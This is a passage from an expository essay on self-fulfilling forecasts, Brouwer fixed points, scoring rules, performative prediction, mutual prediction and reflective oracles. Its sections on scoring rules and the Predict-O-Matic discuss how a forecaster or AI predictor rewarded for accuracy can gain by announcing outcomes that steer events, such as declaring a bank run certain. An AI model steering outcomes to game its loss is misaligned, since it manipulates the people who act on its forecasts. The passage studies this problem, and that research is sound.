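The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if a newspaper announces it. Repeated correction leads to only two of them. Correcting a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.476, and later forecasts approach 0.1. Correcting a forecast of 0.7 gives 0.718, and later forecasts approach 0.9. How likely a run is therefore depends on which forecast the newspaper prints.

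### A number and a self-referring sentence

The number 0.6 and the sentence G of the diagonal lemma are both called fixed points, but the number only solves an equation, and a newspaper could print it without knowing why it is correct. The lemma provides a sentence G for every formula F and does not assume continuity.

The diagonal lemma guarantees that G exists, but not that G is true. Let F(x) be "the newspaper prints the sentence with code x, and a shortage follows". The lemma then gives a sentence G equivalent to "the newspaper prints G, and a shortage follows". G exists even for a town where drivers ignore newspapers and petrol never runs out, but it is false there because no shortage follows. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a forecast that comes true, provided the reaction function is continuous.

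Confusing the two leads to two opposite errors. One is to infer from the diagonal lemma that every audience has a self-confirming forecast, although the underdog election has none. The other is to infer from diagonal arguments about contrary agents that no public forecast of behaviour can be correct. Those arguments use yes-or-no predictions and an agent, like Scriven's, that always does the opposite of what is predicted, whereas the drivers in the petrol example react to the forecast without negating it.

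### Is the reaction continuous?

The forum post *Fixed points and free will* applies Brouwer's theorem to a single agent. The agent reads a list of probabilities for its own actions and then chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on what it has read. If this dependence is continuous, at least one list matches the probabilities the agent uses after reading it. The post acknowledges that this result depends entirely on the assumption of continuity.

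In a letter to a newspaper, *In short*, the cosmologist John Barrow (1998) objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right that an exact fixed point may not exist when outcomes are whole numbers. Suppose that 1,001 people vote, and forecasting k votes for a candidate leads 1,001 − k people to vote for her. No whole number satisfies k = 1,001 − k. But a forecast of 500 votes leads 501 people to vote for her, so it is off by only one vote.

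A version of Brouwer's argument still works when forecasts and results are whole numbers of votes. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than c votes, then the result minus the forecast changes by at most c + 1 at each step. This difference is zero or more at the lowest forecast and zero or less at the highest, so at least one forecast is wrong by at most (c + 1)/2 votes. The guarantee is useless for a single person who either acts or does not, because one step covers the whole range. Barrow's objection is therefore decisive for yes-or-no forecasts of one choice.

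Whether a large group reacts smoothly depends on how its members differ. Each driver may fill up only when the forecast passes a personal threshold. A small change in the forecast affects few drivers if these thresholds are spread out, but the total can jump if many drivers have the same threshold. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off.

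A contributor to the discussion of *Fixed points and free will* raised a different objection, about how an agent reads a number. Suppose a program receives a string of digits, reads only the first digit after the decimal point, and reacts with 0.6 if that digit is 4 or less and with 0.4 otherwise. The reaction depends on only one digit, so it is continuous in the sense that applies to strings of digits. Yet the program behaves like the voters in the underdog election and has no fixed point. The strings 0.4999… and 0.5000… represent the same number, but the program treats them differently. Brouwer's theorem requires the reaction to depend continuously on the number, not on the string that represents it.

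Mathematics cannot establish that a real audience meets this condition. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a critique of Simon, similarly argues that the burden of his proof is not really mathematical. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

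### Knowing how far people will believe the forecast

Even if a self-confirming forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different reaction function and a different correct forecast.

Suppose that a newspaper forecasts a petrol shortage with probability p. The actual probability is 0.4 if no driver believes the newspaper, 0.3 + 0.5p if all of them do, and the average of the two if half of them do. With half believing, the reaction function is 0.35 + 0.25p, and the self-confirming forecast is about 0.47. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that everyone would believe the newspaper would announce 0.6, but the probability of a shortage would then be 0.5.

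In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public prediction can be correct even when no correct private prediction is possible, so the forecaster's main problem is credibility.

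### Forecasts that are right on average

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can do without both continuity and knowledge of the reaction function if each forecast need not be correct by itself. He uses a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. The forecaster keeps a record of past errors, where an error is the outcome minus the forecast. Before each new announcement, it calculates a weighted sum S(p) of these errors for each possible forecast p. The weights can, for example, favour errors from forecasts close to p, so that a positive sum means that such forecasts have been too low. It then follows three rules:

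- if S(1) is zero or more, announce 1;
- otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, announce 0;
- otherwise, announce a p for which S(p) = 0.

In the last case S changes sign between 0 and 1, so it has a zero if it is continuous. The proof of Brouwer's theorem uses the same argument, but here the continuity comes from the forecaster's choice of weights, so the audience's reaction can be arbitrarily abrupt. The method guarantees that certain weighted averages of the errors approach zero, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after hearing the forecast.

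The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which averages one checks. Suppose the forecaster gives all past errors the same weight and faces a contrary agent. It announces 1, and the agent does 0. The sum of errors is now −1, so it announces 0, and the agent does 1. The sum is back to zero, so the cycle repeats. The average forecast and the average outcome are both one half, yet every forecast is as wrong as it can be. Multiplying each error by its forecast before averaging reveals the failure, because the announcements of 1 are always too high.

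Stricter checks make the forecaster do better but do not create a fixed point where none exists. In the underdog election, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The candidate gets 60 per cent of the vote after an announcement of 0.49 and 40 per cent after 0.51, so the average forecast and the average vote share are both 0.5. As the two announcements move closer together, the average error shrinks under any check that changes continuously with the forecast. Yet each announcement, taken separately, is still wrong by about 0.1. Perdomo's claim that one can always predict social events accurately is therefore true only if accuracy is measured by such continuous checks.

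### Do rewards for accuracy lead to self-confirming forecasts?

So far, the forecaster has wanted each announcement to match what follows. A forecaster who wants a reward for accuracy may prefer a different announcement. Let y be 1 if a petrol shortage occurs and 0 if not, and suppose that the newspaper fines its forecaster (p − y)², the quadratic loss. If the shortage has probability q whatever the newspaper prints, the expected fine is

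q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. A payment scheme under which honesty is the only best policy, in this sense, is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

If the forecast affects the event, q is f(p). The forecaster can now reduce the term q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is, by making the event more certain. For f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the whole expression simplifies to 0.30 − 0.1p:

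| Announcement | Probability of a shortage | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The best announcement is 1, although the shortage then happens with probability 0.8. In the bank example, the self-confirming forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes it about 95 per cent likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

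Changing the scoring rule does not generally solve the problem. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so announcing 1 risks an infinite loss. In the petrol example, the best announcement under this rule is about 0.82, and the shortage then happens with probability 0.71. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are reaction functions with exactly one fixed point for which some other announcement scores better than the fixed point. They also show that, under mild assumptions, the best announcement for a randomly chosen smooth reaction function has probability zero of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

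If there are only two outcomes and the steepness of the reaction function has a known limit, a rule can be designed to bring the best announcement as close to a fixed point as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, such as one that pays e⁵⁰ᵖ(51 − 50p) if the event happens and e⁵⁰ᵖ(1 − 50p) if it does not. In the petrol example, the expected payment is e⁵⁰ᵖ(16 − 25p), which is highest at p = 0.62. The shortage then has probability 0.61, so the announcement is wrong by 0.01.

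This accuracy requires very uneven stakes. Under the exponential rule, the penalty for a given small misreport is about 72 billion times as large when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that stakes vary exponentially under every rule with such tight guarantees. They expect an AI system trained on such a rule to predict much less accurately where the stakes are low. The exponential rule also favours one extreme when there are several fixed points. In the bank example, it leads to an announcement near 0.9, and the mirror-image rule leads to one near 0.1.

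With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reaction functions of a given steepness. In simulations with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear reaction functions and found the best announcement under the quadratic rule for 948 of them. The average distance between the announced probabilities and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

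Quadratic loss can still reward a correct forecast when the outcome is a quantity, such as inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster whose forecast guides a policymaker. If the forecaster knows how the policymaker will react, the best forecast is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The forecast changes the average outcome but not the remaining uncertainty, so the forecaster gains nothing by distorting the forecast.

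The result changes if the reaction is uncertain. Suppose that inflation will be 6 − ap after a forecast of p per cent, where a is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecast of 4 is correct on average, since inflation will be 6 or 2, and its expected squared error is 4. A forecast of 3.6 has an expected squared error of 3.6, although average inflation is then 4.2. The lower forecast provokes a smaller reaction, so the forecaster is less uncertain about inflation.

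### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers study such problems as performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have had a lower loss on the outcomes that followed it. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have had a lower loss when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself cause. In the petrol example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

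How a program learns determines which of the two it approaches. Gradient descent changes a forecast in small steps that lower the loss. If each step takes account of how the forecast affects the event, the petrol forecast rises to 1, because the expected loss, 0.30 − 0.1p, falls as p rises. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post whose material became part of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, considers steps that treat the current probability of the event as fixed. At p = 0.8 the shortage has probability 0.7, so the forecast moves down. At p = 0.5 the shortage has probability 0.55, so the forecast moves up, and it eventually settles at 0.6. Prediction markets with many small traders also come close to fixed points.

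Perdomo disagrees with Oesterheld and colleagues about which kind of forecast is better. Perdomo describes an audience that nearly complies with any forecast. If the forecast probability is p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. Forecasts that alternate just above and below 0.5 are right on average, but their expected loss is about 0.25, the worst possible here. Announcing 0 has an expected loss of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that good predictions must steer events as well as match them. Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasts that people can base decisions on, and they regard any incentive to steer as undesirable. Low expected loss doesn't settle the disagreement, because announcing that a bank run is certain also has a low loss.

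### Would the Predict-O-Matic look for fixed points?

Demski's imaginary Predict-O-Matic learns to predict well while people act on its predictions. John_Maxwell argued that by default it would not make self-fulfilling prophecies, because it would model itself like any other object in the world. One commenter replied that training keeps whatever predicts well. If the machine happened to learn a way to find fixed points, which are predictions that come true when people act on them, training would preserve that method. The commenter accepted that this is unlikely if the training data contain only events that the machine could not influence.

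The petrol example shows a gap in the commenter's reply. If engineers keep whichever predictor has the lowest average loss, they will prefer one that announces 1 to one that announces the fixed point, 0.6. Training in small steps on recorded outcomes is more likely to lead to 0.6, because each step ignores the prediction's effect on the outcome. So "training favours accurate predictions" may mean that training favours fixed points, or that it favours predictions that make events easier to predict.

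A machine might also reach fixed points without any goal of finding them. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes three ways this could happen:

- The machine believes that some predictor, perhaps itself, is always right. It revises its story of the future until that predictor's forecast agrees with the rest of the story.
- The machine simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another, until the innermost copy crashes. Each outer copy then predicts what happens after the prediction of the copy inside it.
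- Its operators keep asking the same question, and each answer takes account of their reaction to the previous one.

In its simplest form, each process applies the reaction function repeatedly. If the innermost copy crashes without making a forecast, the next copy predicts 0.4, the probability of a shortage when nobody has forecast one. The copies further out predict 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, approaching 0.6. The layers approach a fixed point only for some reaction functions, though the follow-up claims that every layer comes one step closer to one. In the underdog election the layers alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, and in the bank example they move away from 0.6. John_Maxwell later conceded in a comment that a machine revising its story might not reach a fixed point.

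Demski doubted that one can sharply distinguish searching for fixed points from drifting into them. He imagined a person who often does what a machine predicts, if she can understand how to do it. The machine learns her habits, its predictions make her more regular, and it then predicts the more regular behaviour. Together they reach a fixed point, although neither is searching for one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it can skip some of the steps and give a forecast closer to the end result. The machine then does part of the search itself, although nobody designed it to.

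John_Maxwell suggests asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its answer. In the petrol example the answer is 0.4. This is Grunberg and Modigliani's private prediction, and it requires no fixed point. But if the newspaper prints 0.4 as an ordinary forecast and every driver believes it, the probability of a shortage rises to 0.5. To avoid misleading its readers, the newspaper would also have to say that 0.4 is the probability if everyone ignores the forecast.

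## Two agents that predict each other

In the petrol example, the newspaper predicts its readers, but they do not predict it. When two agents try to predict each other, each prediction has to take the other into account. In *Diagonalization*, the forum writer habryka (2025) claimed that two agents cannot both succeed, arguing that perfect mutual prediction would start an infinite regress and "break the halting problem".

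The post is about conflict with a more competent adversary. In the extreme case, the adversary can predict with little effort everything a person will do, including how she will react to being predicted. habryka pictures the stronger agent as containing the weaker one and being able to treat it like any other part of its environment.

Vladimir Nesov objected in a comment that the claim holds only if one agent acts against the other's prediction. The halting problem rules out only a method that is right about every program, and predicting a particular program is often easy. Suppose two programs each receive the other's text, check that its only "return" line is "return 0", predict 0, and then return 0. Both predictions are correct. The regress arises only when each agent predicts by running the other, as two copies of `copycat` do. Two FairBots avoid it by searching for proofs.

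Nesov also doubted that ranking agents by size is useful. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can simulate the predictor, the predictor is weaker than the agent, and the agent gets the million only if it stays predictable.

habryka accepted the correction and rewrote the proof. The revised version of *Diagonalization* considers two players of rock-paper-scissors who predict each other perfectly and then choose the move that beats the predicted one. If A predicts rock, A plays paper. B predicts paper and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong.

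The same thing happens whatever A predicts. Let w(x) be the move that beats x, so w takes rock to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. If A plays a, B plays b and both predictions are correct, then a = w(b) and b = w(a), so

a = w(w(a)).

Applying w twice takes rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock, so no move satisfies this equation.

The revised post states the result for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, "without nash equilibria". A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Rock-paper-scissors, the post's own example, has one in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3, so the condition as written excludes it. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. The argument needs only the weaker condition that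 the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, which do not randomise. If two players correctly predict each other's moves and both respond in the best way, their moves are by definition a pure equilibrium, so two such players can exist only in a game that has one.

### Two meanings of "diagonalise"

habryka and Nesov also use the word "diagonalise" differently. For habryka, the better predictor does the diagonalising. It simulates its opponent, including the opponent's flawed model of it, and picks the action that best exploits the flaws. He traces the word to the 2012 post in which Vladimir_Nesov described the diagonal step.

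In Nesov's usage, an agent diagonalises against a predictor by preventing it from making a prediction at all, rather than by making the prediction false. The diagonal step similarly prevents the theory S from proving what the agent will do.

Suppose Ann always plays the move that beats Bob's previous move, because she expects him to repeat it. Bob knows this. After playing rock, he expects Ann to play paper, so he plays scissors. He then expects her to play rock, so he plays paper, and he wins every round this way. In habryka's sense, Bob diagonalises against Ann. In Nesov's sense he does not, because Ann still makes a prediction in every round, even though it is always false.

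In the discussion, habryka said he wanted a word for the broader activity of simulating other agents to get around their predictions. He mentioned "levelling", a poker term for anticipating what an opponent thinks you are thinking.

### Matching pennies and a coordination game

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In a coordination game, the players want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right.

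Let 0 and 1 stand for the two options, and suppose that both agents correctly predict each other's choice and respond in the best way:

| | Matching pennies | Two drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Best response of the agent choosing a | a = b | a = b |
| Best response of the agent choosing b | b = 1 − a | b = a |
| Pairs (a, b) that satisfy both equations | none | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

Matching pennies leads to a = 1 − a, the same equation as the box with two lamps. The contradiction arises only if both players predict correctly and play to win. If both always show heads, they can predict each other perfectly, although the mismatcher loses every round. If the mismatcher shows tails without predicting anything, the matcher can predict this and win.

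The drivers' equations have two solutions, so both drivers can predict correctly, but the equations do not determine which solution to expect. If each driver is a program that runs the other, neither program halts, even though either solution would be consistent. So an infinite regress is not evidence that correct predictions are impossible. In matching pennies, by contrast, no method of prediction helps, because no pair of definite predictions is correct.

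### Can a machine be a perfectly rational player?

Game theorists had met this problem decades earlier. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) argued that no machine can be a perfectly rational player. The second part of the paper (Binmore, 1988) explores what modelling rational players as computing machines involves. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's text. A perfectly rational program would make a best response to every opponent.

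Let R be any program that plays the matcher and always halts. A mismatcher can run R on the mismatcher's own text to find which side R will show, then show the other side. R loses, so it is not perfectly rational. Because the mismatcher receives R's text as input, the same mismatcher defeats every matcher that always halts.

The result changes if programs may run forever, but then the game needs a rule for players who never answer. If they count as showing heads, the matcher can use `copycat`, which runs its opponent and shows the same side. If the opponent halts, the coins agree. If the opponent runs forever, so does `copycat`, and both count as showing heads. The matcher therefore has a perfectly rational program and the mismatcher has none. If never answering counted as heads for one player and tails for the other, the mismatcher would have the perfectly rational program instead.

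In the drivers' game, both players have a perfectly rational program if a program that never answers counts as choosing "left" for either player. So whether a machine can be perfectly rational depends on the game and its rule for programs that never answer, which the usual definition of a game doesn't specify. No referee could apply such a rule in every case, because the halting problem is undecidable.

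### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit on mutual prediction that assumes nothing about computing power or the laws of physics. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device consists of two functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, and the conclusion function Y gives its final answer, yes or no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

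Let Γ be any quantity that depends on the history and can take at least two values, such as tomorrow's weather in Paris. A device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history where X = x, the device answers yes if Γ = γ and no otherwise.

Device A infers device B if it infers B's conclusion. To do this, A needs one setup for the question "Will B answer yes?" and another for "Will B answer no?" Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The theorem is that no two distinguishable devices infer each other.

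To prove it, suppose A and B infer each other. Then A has a setup in which it correctly answers "Will B answer yes?", and B has one in which it correctly answers "Will A answer no?" Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, A answers yes exactly when B does, and B answers yes exactly when A answers no. As in matching pennies, no pair of answers meets both conditions.

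With other combinations of questions, both devices can be right. If both are asked "Will the other answer yes?", their answers only have to agree, as in the drivers' game, and if both are asked "Will the other answer no?", their answers only have to differ. Two devices could infer each other if something linked their setups so that they always faced the same question. Wolpert's theorem depends on a definition under which each device must be able to answer either question correctly, whatever the other device is doing, so it does not rule out two agents predicting each other in a particular situation.

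The later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also covers strong inference, in which one device's setup can force any chosen setup on the other. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

The definition also limits a single device. No device can correctly answer "Will you answer no?", although either answer to "Will you answer yes?" is correct. Wolpert shows that the first question can be rephrased as one about the distant future. In a deterministic, classical world, the laws of physics map all the states in which a computer displays "yes" at noon to a set of states at midnight. Asking whether the world will be outside this set at midnight is equivalent to asking whether the computer will display "no" at noon. The computer gets this wrong even if its program contains the correct answer, because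 only the displayed conclusion counts. Similarly, the predictor in the press-red case knew that the green lamp would light but could not say so with its buttons.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optical version of that box. A photon passes through an interferometer and reaches one of two detectors, depending on a phase setting. A computer predicts which detector will click, and a controller then chooses the phase that sends the photon to the other one. The contradiction arises only if the description of the experiment can influence the phase setting through the predictor within a single run. Wani and colleagues call a design "Gödel-safe" if it blocks this influence. Such a design can still use the description to configure later runs.

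### Reflective oracles

Players of matching pennies can predict each other consistently if they predict probabilities. If both show heads with probability 1/2 and both know this, neither can do better by changing strategy. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, give programs such predictions.

An ordinary oracle cannot report the output of every program that consults it, because a program could ask about itself and then output something other than the oracle's answer. The usual solution is a hierarchy in which each oracle answers questions only about programs that use weaker oracles or none. But two agents in such a hierarchy cannot both reason about each other, since each would need a stronger oracle than the other.

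Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, defines reflective oracles for programs that output 0 or 1. The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a program T, an input w and a fraction p from 0 to 1, and it asks:

Is the probability that T outputs 1 on input w greater than p?

T may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes or no, and it may choose its answer at random, independently each time. It is reflective if for every T and w there is a number q such that

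P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0)

and the oracle follows three rules:

- if p is less than q, it answers yes;
- if p is greater than q, it answers no;
- if p equals q, it may answer yes with any probability.

If T is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1, q is the probability that T outputs 1. If T may run forever, q can have a range of values. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2, q may be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. For the earlier program `same`, which never outputs anything, q may be any number from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers about `same` give no information about how `same` behaves.

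Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain how such an oracle deals with a contrary program:

```
contrary:
  let r be my own text
  ask the oracle whether r outputs 1
    with probability greater than 1/2
  if the answer is yes, return 0
  otherwise, return 1
```

This program always halts, so q is the probability that it outputs 1. If q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, so the program would return 0 and q would be 0. If q were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, so the program would return 1 and q would be 1. So q is 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, as the third rule permits.

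No announcement was correct for the earlier agent whose reaction function jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. `contrary` reacts similarly, but the oracle gives it only a yes or no answer, not the value of q. At the threshold that answer can be random, so `contrary` can output 1 with any probability between 0 and 1, including the value 1/2 that the jump skips.

A program can narrow down q by asking about other thresholds. If it halves the interval with each query, ten queries locate q to within 1/1,024. But it cannot establish that q is exactly 1/2, because a random yes at the threshold looks the same as a certain yes below it.

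Now let the matcher and the mismatcher consult the same oracle. Each asks whether the other shows heads with probability greater than 1/2. The matcher shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no, and the mismatcher does the reverse. If the mismatcher showed heads with probability greater than 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always get the answer yes and show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. So the mismatcher shows heads with probability 1/2, which means that the oracle answers its query at random. The oracle may do so only if the matcher also shows heads with probability 1/2. The players therefore reach the game's only equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle rather than from their programs.

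If two drivers use the same reflective oracle to predict which side of the road the other will choose, and each chooses the side they expect, there are three consistent results: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses a side with probability 1/2. Different oracles may give different results. Sharing an oracle makes the drivers' predictions consistent but does not guarantee a good outcome, because in the third case they choose different sides half the time.

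### Why reflective oracles exist, and why no program is one

A list O describes an oracle by giving the probability that it answers yes to each possible query. O determines how every program that consults the oracle behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the three rules allow. Each list O therefore has a set of lists that the rules allow, and the oracle is reflective if O belongs to that set.

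Let a be the probability of a yes answer to the single query that `contrary` makes. The program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, so the acceptable answer is yes if a is below 1/2, no if a is above 1/2, and any answer if a equals 1/2. Only a = 1/2 satisfies these conditions.

To handle all queries at once, the existence proof uses a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to rules that assign a set of points to each point. The generalisation requires that the average of any two acceptable lists is also acceptable, and that acceptable lists stay acceptable in the limit as O changes gradually. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, allowing either yes or no would break the first condition, because the average of the two would not be acceptable, and allowing only one of them would break the second. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists without constructing one.

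No ordinary program can replace the oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose that a program V could. By the recursion theorem, there is a program D that calculates from V's code, to within 0.1, the probability that V answers yes when asked whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. D returns 0 if the calculated number is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If D returns 1, V must always answer yes, so the calculated number is at least 0.9 and D returns 0. If D returns 0, V must always answer no, so the calculated number is at most 0.1 and D returns 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction. The argument does not rule out a reflective oracle, because an oracle has no code from which D could calculate its probabilities. A program can only estimate them by querying the oracle repeatedly, and when the true value is 1/2, the estimates fall above or below 1/2 at random.

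Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the oracle's probability for each query. There may be no way to tell how close a given guess is. Stopping the series at a fixed stage gives an ordinary program, and D's method shows that this program is wrong about some other program. Wyeth and colleagues extend the 2016 result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

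### Learning to predict another learner

Reflective oracles were central to solving a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Two players repeat a game forever. Each starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might follow. Each then updates this prior by Bayes' rule and chooses actions that maximise expected reward. The players learn to predict each other if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. But that strategy is itself a best response to a prior. The grain-of-truth problem is therefore to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

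Some small classes have this property. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates up to round t, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. A player who is nearly certain that the other follows g₁₀ does best by following g₉, which defects one round earlier and is also in the class.

The class of all computable strategies is much larger, but it does not have the property. Suppose a matcher could learn to predict every computable strategy in repeated matching pennies. If the matcher's own strategy were computable, a mismatcher could run it and show the opposite side in every round. The mismatcher's strategy would then also be computable, but the matcher would never learn to predict it.

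Foster and Young gave a more general reason for pessimism in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001). They proved that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. A player has to act in the current round while trying to predict the opponent's next action, and the opponent may react to what it does.

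Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in 2016. Their class consists of all strategies that programs can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. Because programs can use the oracle to estimate each other's probabilities, the class also includes a mixture of all its strategies, which a player can use as a prior.

The class also contains best responses. To choose between two actions, a program can write a second program that outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when the first action has the higher expected reward, and then query the oracle about it. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then a best response. These random answers also explain how players can reach equilibria that involve randomising, although Bayesian reasoning never requires them to randomise.

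Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It focused on players who do not know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over the class come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

They also prove a result for extensive-form games, in which players act over time and may see only part of what the others do. The players need not know the game or each other's strategies. Each player uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1 over time. These results assume that every player's strategy belongs to the class,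 so all the strategies depend on the same oracle. Foster and Young's theorem shows that rationality alone would not be enough.

### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

The Bayesian players above predict each other but treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this separation. Each of their agents assigns probabilities to whole "universes", which include its own actions as well as everything it observes. Reflective oracles let the agents give positive probability to the true universe, even when it contains other agents of the same kind. The agents can then form consistent predictions of each other without working through an endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict".

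An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. The framework gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe that contains two copies of one program has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated programs. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, let s be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating then yields 3s dollars on average, and defecting yields

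4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s.

Cooperating is better if s is greater than 2/3. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best according to that agent's beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. They prove that their agents come close to such an equilibrium.

Two copies can predict each other correctly whether both cooperate or both defect, so correct prediction does not determine whether they should cooperate. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on how an agent should evaluate the action it does not take. Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

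Kusum applies reflective oracles to a single predictor of an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The predictor is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that mixes a large class of hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones. The usual mixture's forecasts are not computable, so its hypotheses cannot in general use them. With a reflective oracle, the mixture belongs to the class it mixes, so it can predict sources that use its forecasts.

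Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The standard form of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, although a rescaled version succeeds. Kusum's proof for the reflective version uses a hypothesis that predicts each repeated bit with certainty and copies the mixture's forecasts for the other bits. A forecast that gives probability x to the bit that occurs has a loss of −log₂ x. Because the hypothesis belongs to the class, the mixture's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, say 100. The two have the same loss on the odd-numbered bits and the hypothesis has none on the even-numbered bits, so the mixture's total loss on the even-numbered bits is at most 100. It therefore gives the correct repeated bit a probability below 1/2 fewer than 100 times, however long the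 sequence continues.

### Is a probability a prediction?

habryka's original claim was about predicting what another agent will do. In matching pennies, a reflective oracle tells each player that the other will show heads with probability 1/2. This is correct, but a player who relies on it guesses the other's choice correctly only half the time, no more often than someone who knows nothing about the opponent. The oracle therefore does not refute the revised argument, which concerns definite predictions. What refutes the original claim is the existence of games like the drivers', where both players can make correct definite predictions without any oracle.

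A player needs only her opponent's probabilities to choose a best response. Probabilities also matter for protection against an adversary, the subject of habryka's post. If an adversary knows that a player will choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, it still wins only a third of the rounds on average, whatever it plays. A commenter on *Diagonalization* noted that this defence assumes a hidden source of randomness. If the player chooses her moves by a deterministic procedure that the adversary can calculate, the adversary knows her next move and wins every round. She cannot then also predict the adversary correctly and play to win, because their moves would again have to satisfy a = w(w(a)).

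## Probabilities for one's own choices and beliefs

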